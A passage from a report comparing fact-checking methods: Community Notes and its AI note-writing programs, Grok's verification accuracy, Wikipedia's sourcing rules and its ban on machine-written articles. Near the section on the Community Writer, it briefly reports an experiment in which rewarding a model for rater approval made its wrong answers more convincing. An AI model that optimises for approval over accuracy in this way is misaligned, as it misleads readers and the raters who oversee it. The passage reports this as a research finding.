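Rating seems to have become slightly faster since then. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, found a median of about six hours between a note and its verdict in data from September 2025 to March 2026. The study covered all subjects, though, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

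Few doubtful posts get a visible note. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6% of them, and 3.3% displayed a note.

That figure makes the coverage look worse than it is, because many of the posts needed no correction. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on these posts, but X does not display such notes, so readers who doubt a true post get no help from the system.

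Grok is not a neutral judge either. In earlier work that Wack and Warren cite, its verdicts on 188 posts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The professionals matched one another only 59.3% of the time, so Grok's low figure reflects the difficulty of the posts as much as its own performance.

The notes that do appear seem to be mostly accurate, at least on well-studied subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But when Wu and colleagues automatically tested health notes that the crowd had rated helpful, only 73% passed all three tests, which covered relevance, faithfulness to the cited sources and helpfulness. They concluded that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. However, language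 models ran these tests, so some of the failures may be the models' mistakes, and a note can fail the helpfulness test without containing an error.

Volunteers also depend on professionals. *Community Notes* (2025) found that only 3.2% of notes cite a certified fact-checking organisation. Raters rejected 1.2% of those notes, compared with 3.8% of the others. Many more notes presumably cite ordinary news reports, which also depend on checking by other people.

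### Programs that write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run programs that write notes, though human volunteers still do all the rating. A program has to pass automatic quality tests before it can publish. Its daily limit then depends on its number of helpful notes minus its number of rejected ones, as a share of all its notes that attracted enough ratings. At 10%, it can publish 50 notes a day, and at 20%, it can publish 500.

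Programs took over much of the note-writing within a year. In the R Street Institute's data, they wrote 7.4% of all notes, and 18.0% of their notes became visible, compared with 8.9% of human ones. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Miller and colleagues report that by June one program, the Community Writer, supplied 52% of the notes on display. X's own Community Notes team built it and runs it through several accounts, so counting accounts can overstate the number of independent writers. X has also added Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and volunteers improve, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

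The programs have added notes without simply replacing those written by people. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in about a year. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from programs, and 30% had notes only from people.

Li and Bakker, working outside X, tested their own program on live posts for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the program's notes helpful more often than the human ones, although the difference was small on the right. The program did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and showed little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

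When raters rejected notes written by programs, the most common reason was that the note was unnecessary. The R Street Institute describes one that correctly explained where a cartoon character came from, under a post that was only a joke.

The Community Writer includes a version of Grok trained on notes that people had found helpful and another model that predicts whether raters will like a draft. After publishing a note, the program monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings. The whole process rewards approval, and in the experiment with hurried raters, rewarding a model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing. Nobody has shown that this has happened with notes, but Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, which would all look good even if it had.

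### Wikipedia's rules on sources and machine-written text

Wikipedia's central rule is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to confirm a statement in a reliable published source. Editors do not have to decide whether the statement is true. They can remove a statement that has no such source, even if they believe it, and they may not publish their own discoveries.

This replaces a question strangers can argue about forever with one they can usually settle by checking a book. It also means Wikipedia would give 1912 as the bridge's date, because the guidebooks count as reliable sources and the granddaughter's forum post does not. If a local history journal published the letters she inherited, editors could change the date the same day.

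The source ratings used in the comparison with Grokipedia come from a public list that editors maintain, and a blacklist blocks links to the worst sites. Anyone can read and reopen the discussions behind the ratings, though people who dislike the results say the list is politically biased.

Machine-written text strains this system because a chatbot can invent references faster than volunteers can look them up. Researchers at Princeton estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 contained AI-generated text. A year later, English Wikipedia let editors nominate suspected cases for rapid deletion.

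In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors can still use them to correct their own prose and to translate from other language editions. The site now warns people who paste text with hidden traces of a chatbot, and since September a filter has logged citations that a chatbot may have produced. A careful user can get past these measures, so the ban depends heavily on editors who check references.

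X lets programs write notes and relies on people to judge them, while Wikipedia mostly keeps programs from writing. X's approach suits short notes that hundreds of people rate. It would suit an encyclopedia less well, because an article on a little-known bridge may have only one or two regular editors.

### Scale, manipulation and appeals

| Method | Scale | What can mislead it | Who can contest a result |
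|---|---|---|---|
| Model fact-checker | Billions of claims, for a company that can pay | Planted pages, and errors shared with its training text | Anyone the operator allows |
| Scoring sites by their facts | 119 million pages in 2015 | Sites that copy one another, and trivial facts | Anyone the operator allows |
| Community Notes | 3.1 million notes by October 2026 | Coordinated raters, and errors that both sides share | Volunteers, by rating a note or writing another |
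| Wikipedia | About seven million English articles | A false claim in an accepted source, and organised editing | Anyone, in a public discussion |

Only the two automatic methods come close to working at the scale of a training corpus. Volunteers have written about one Community Note for every 180,000 claims in a 15-trillion-token corpus, and most of those notes never appeared. The R Street Institute counted 908 ratings for every human-written note that did appear, which takes almost 23 hours of volunteers' time at its assumed 1.5 minutes per rating. Notes written by programs needed about a third as much time.

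Scale matters less if the aim is to correct what people are reading now. In Wack and Warren's sample, 3.3% of posts had a visible note, and those posts had received 5.3% of the likes, so notes tend to appear on more popular posts.

None of the methods is safe from manipulation. Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated accounts could fake agreement in the core of the Community Notes program, and X has since added protections. They found this partly because X publishes the program and its ratings, so outsiders can rerun its decisions. If a company filtered its corpus with a private fact-checker, the fact-checker would be harder to attack this way, but outsiders would also have more trouble finding its mistakes.

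The methods differ most in what someone can do about a wrong result. The engineer's granddaughter could take her letters to Wikipedia's discussion page and learn what kind of source the editors would accept. On X she could propose a note, but only if somebody had posted the wrong date there. If a fact-checking model had deleted her forum post from a corpus, she would probably never find out.
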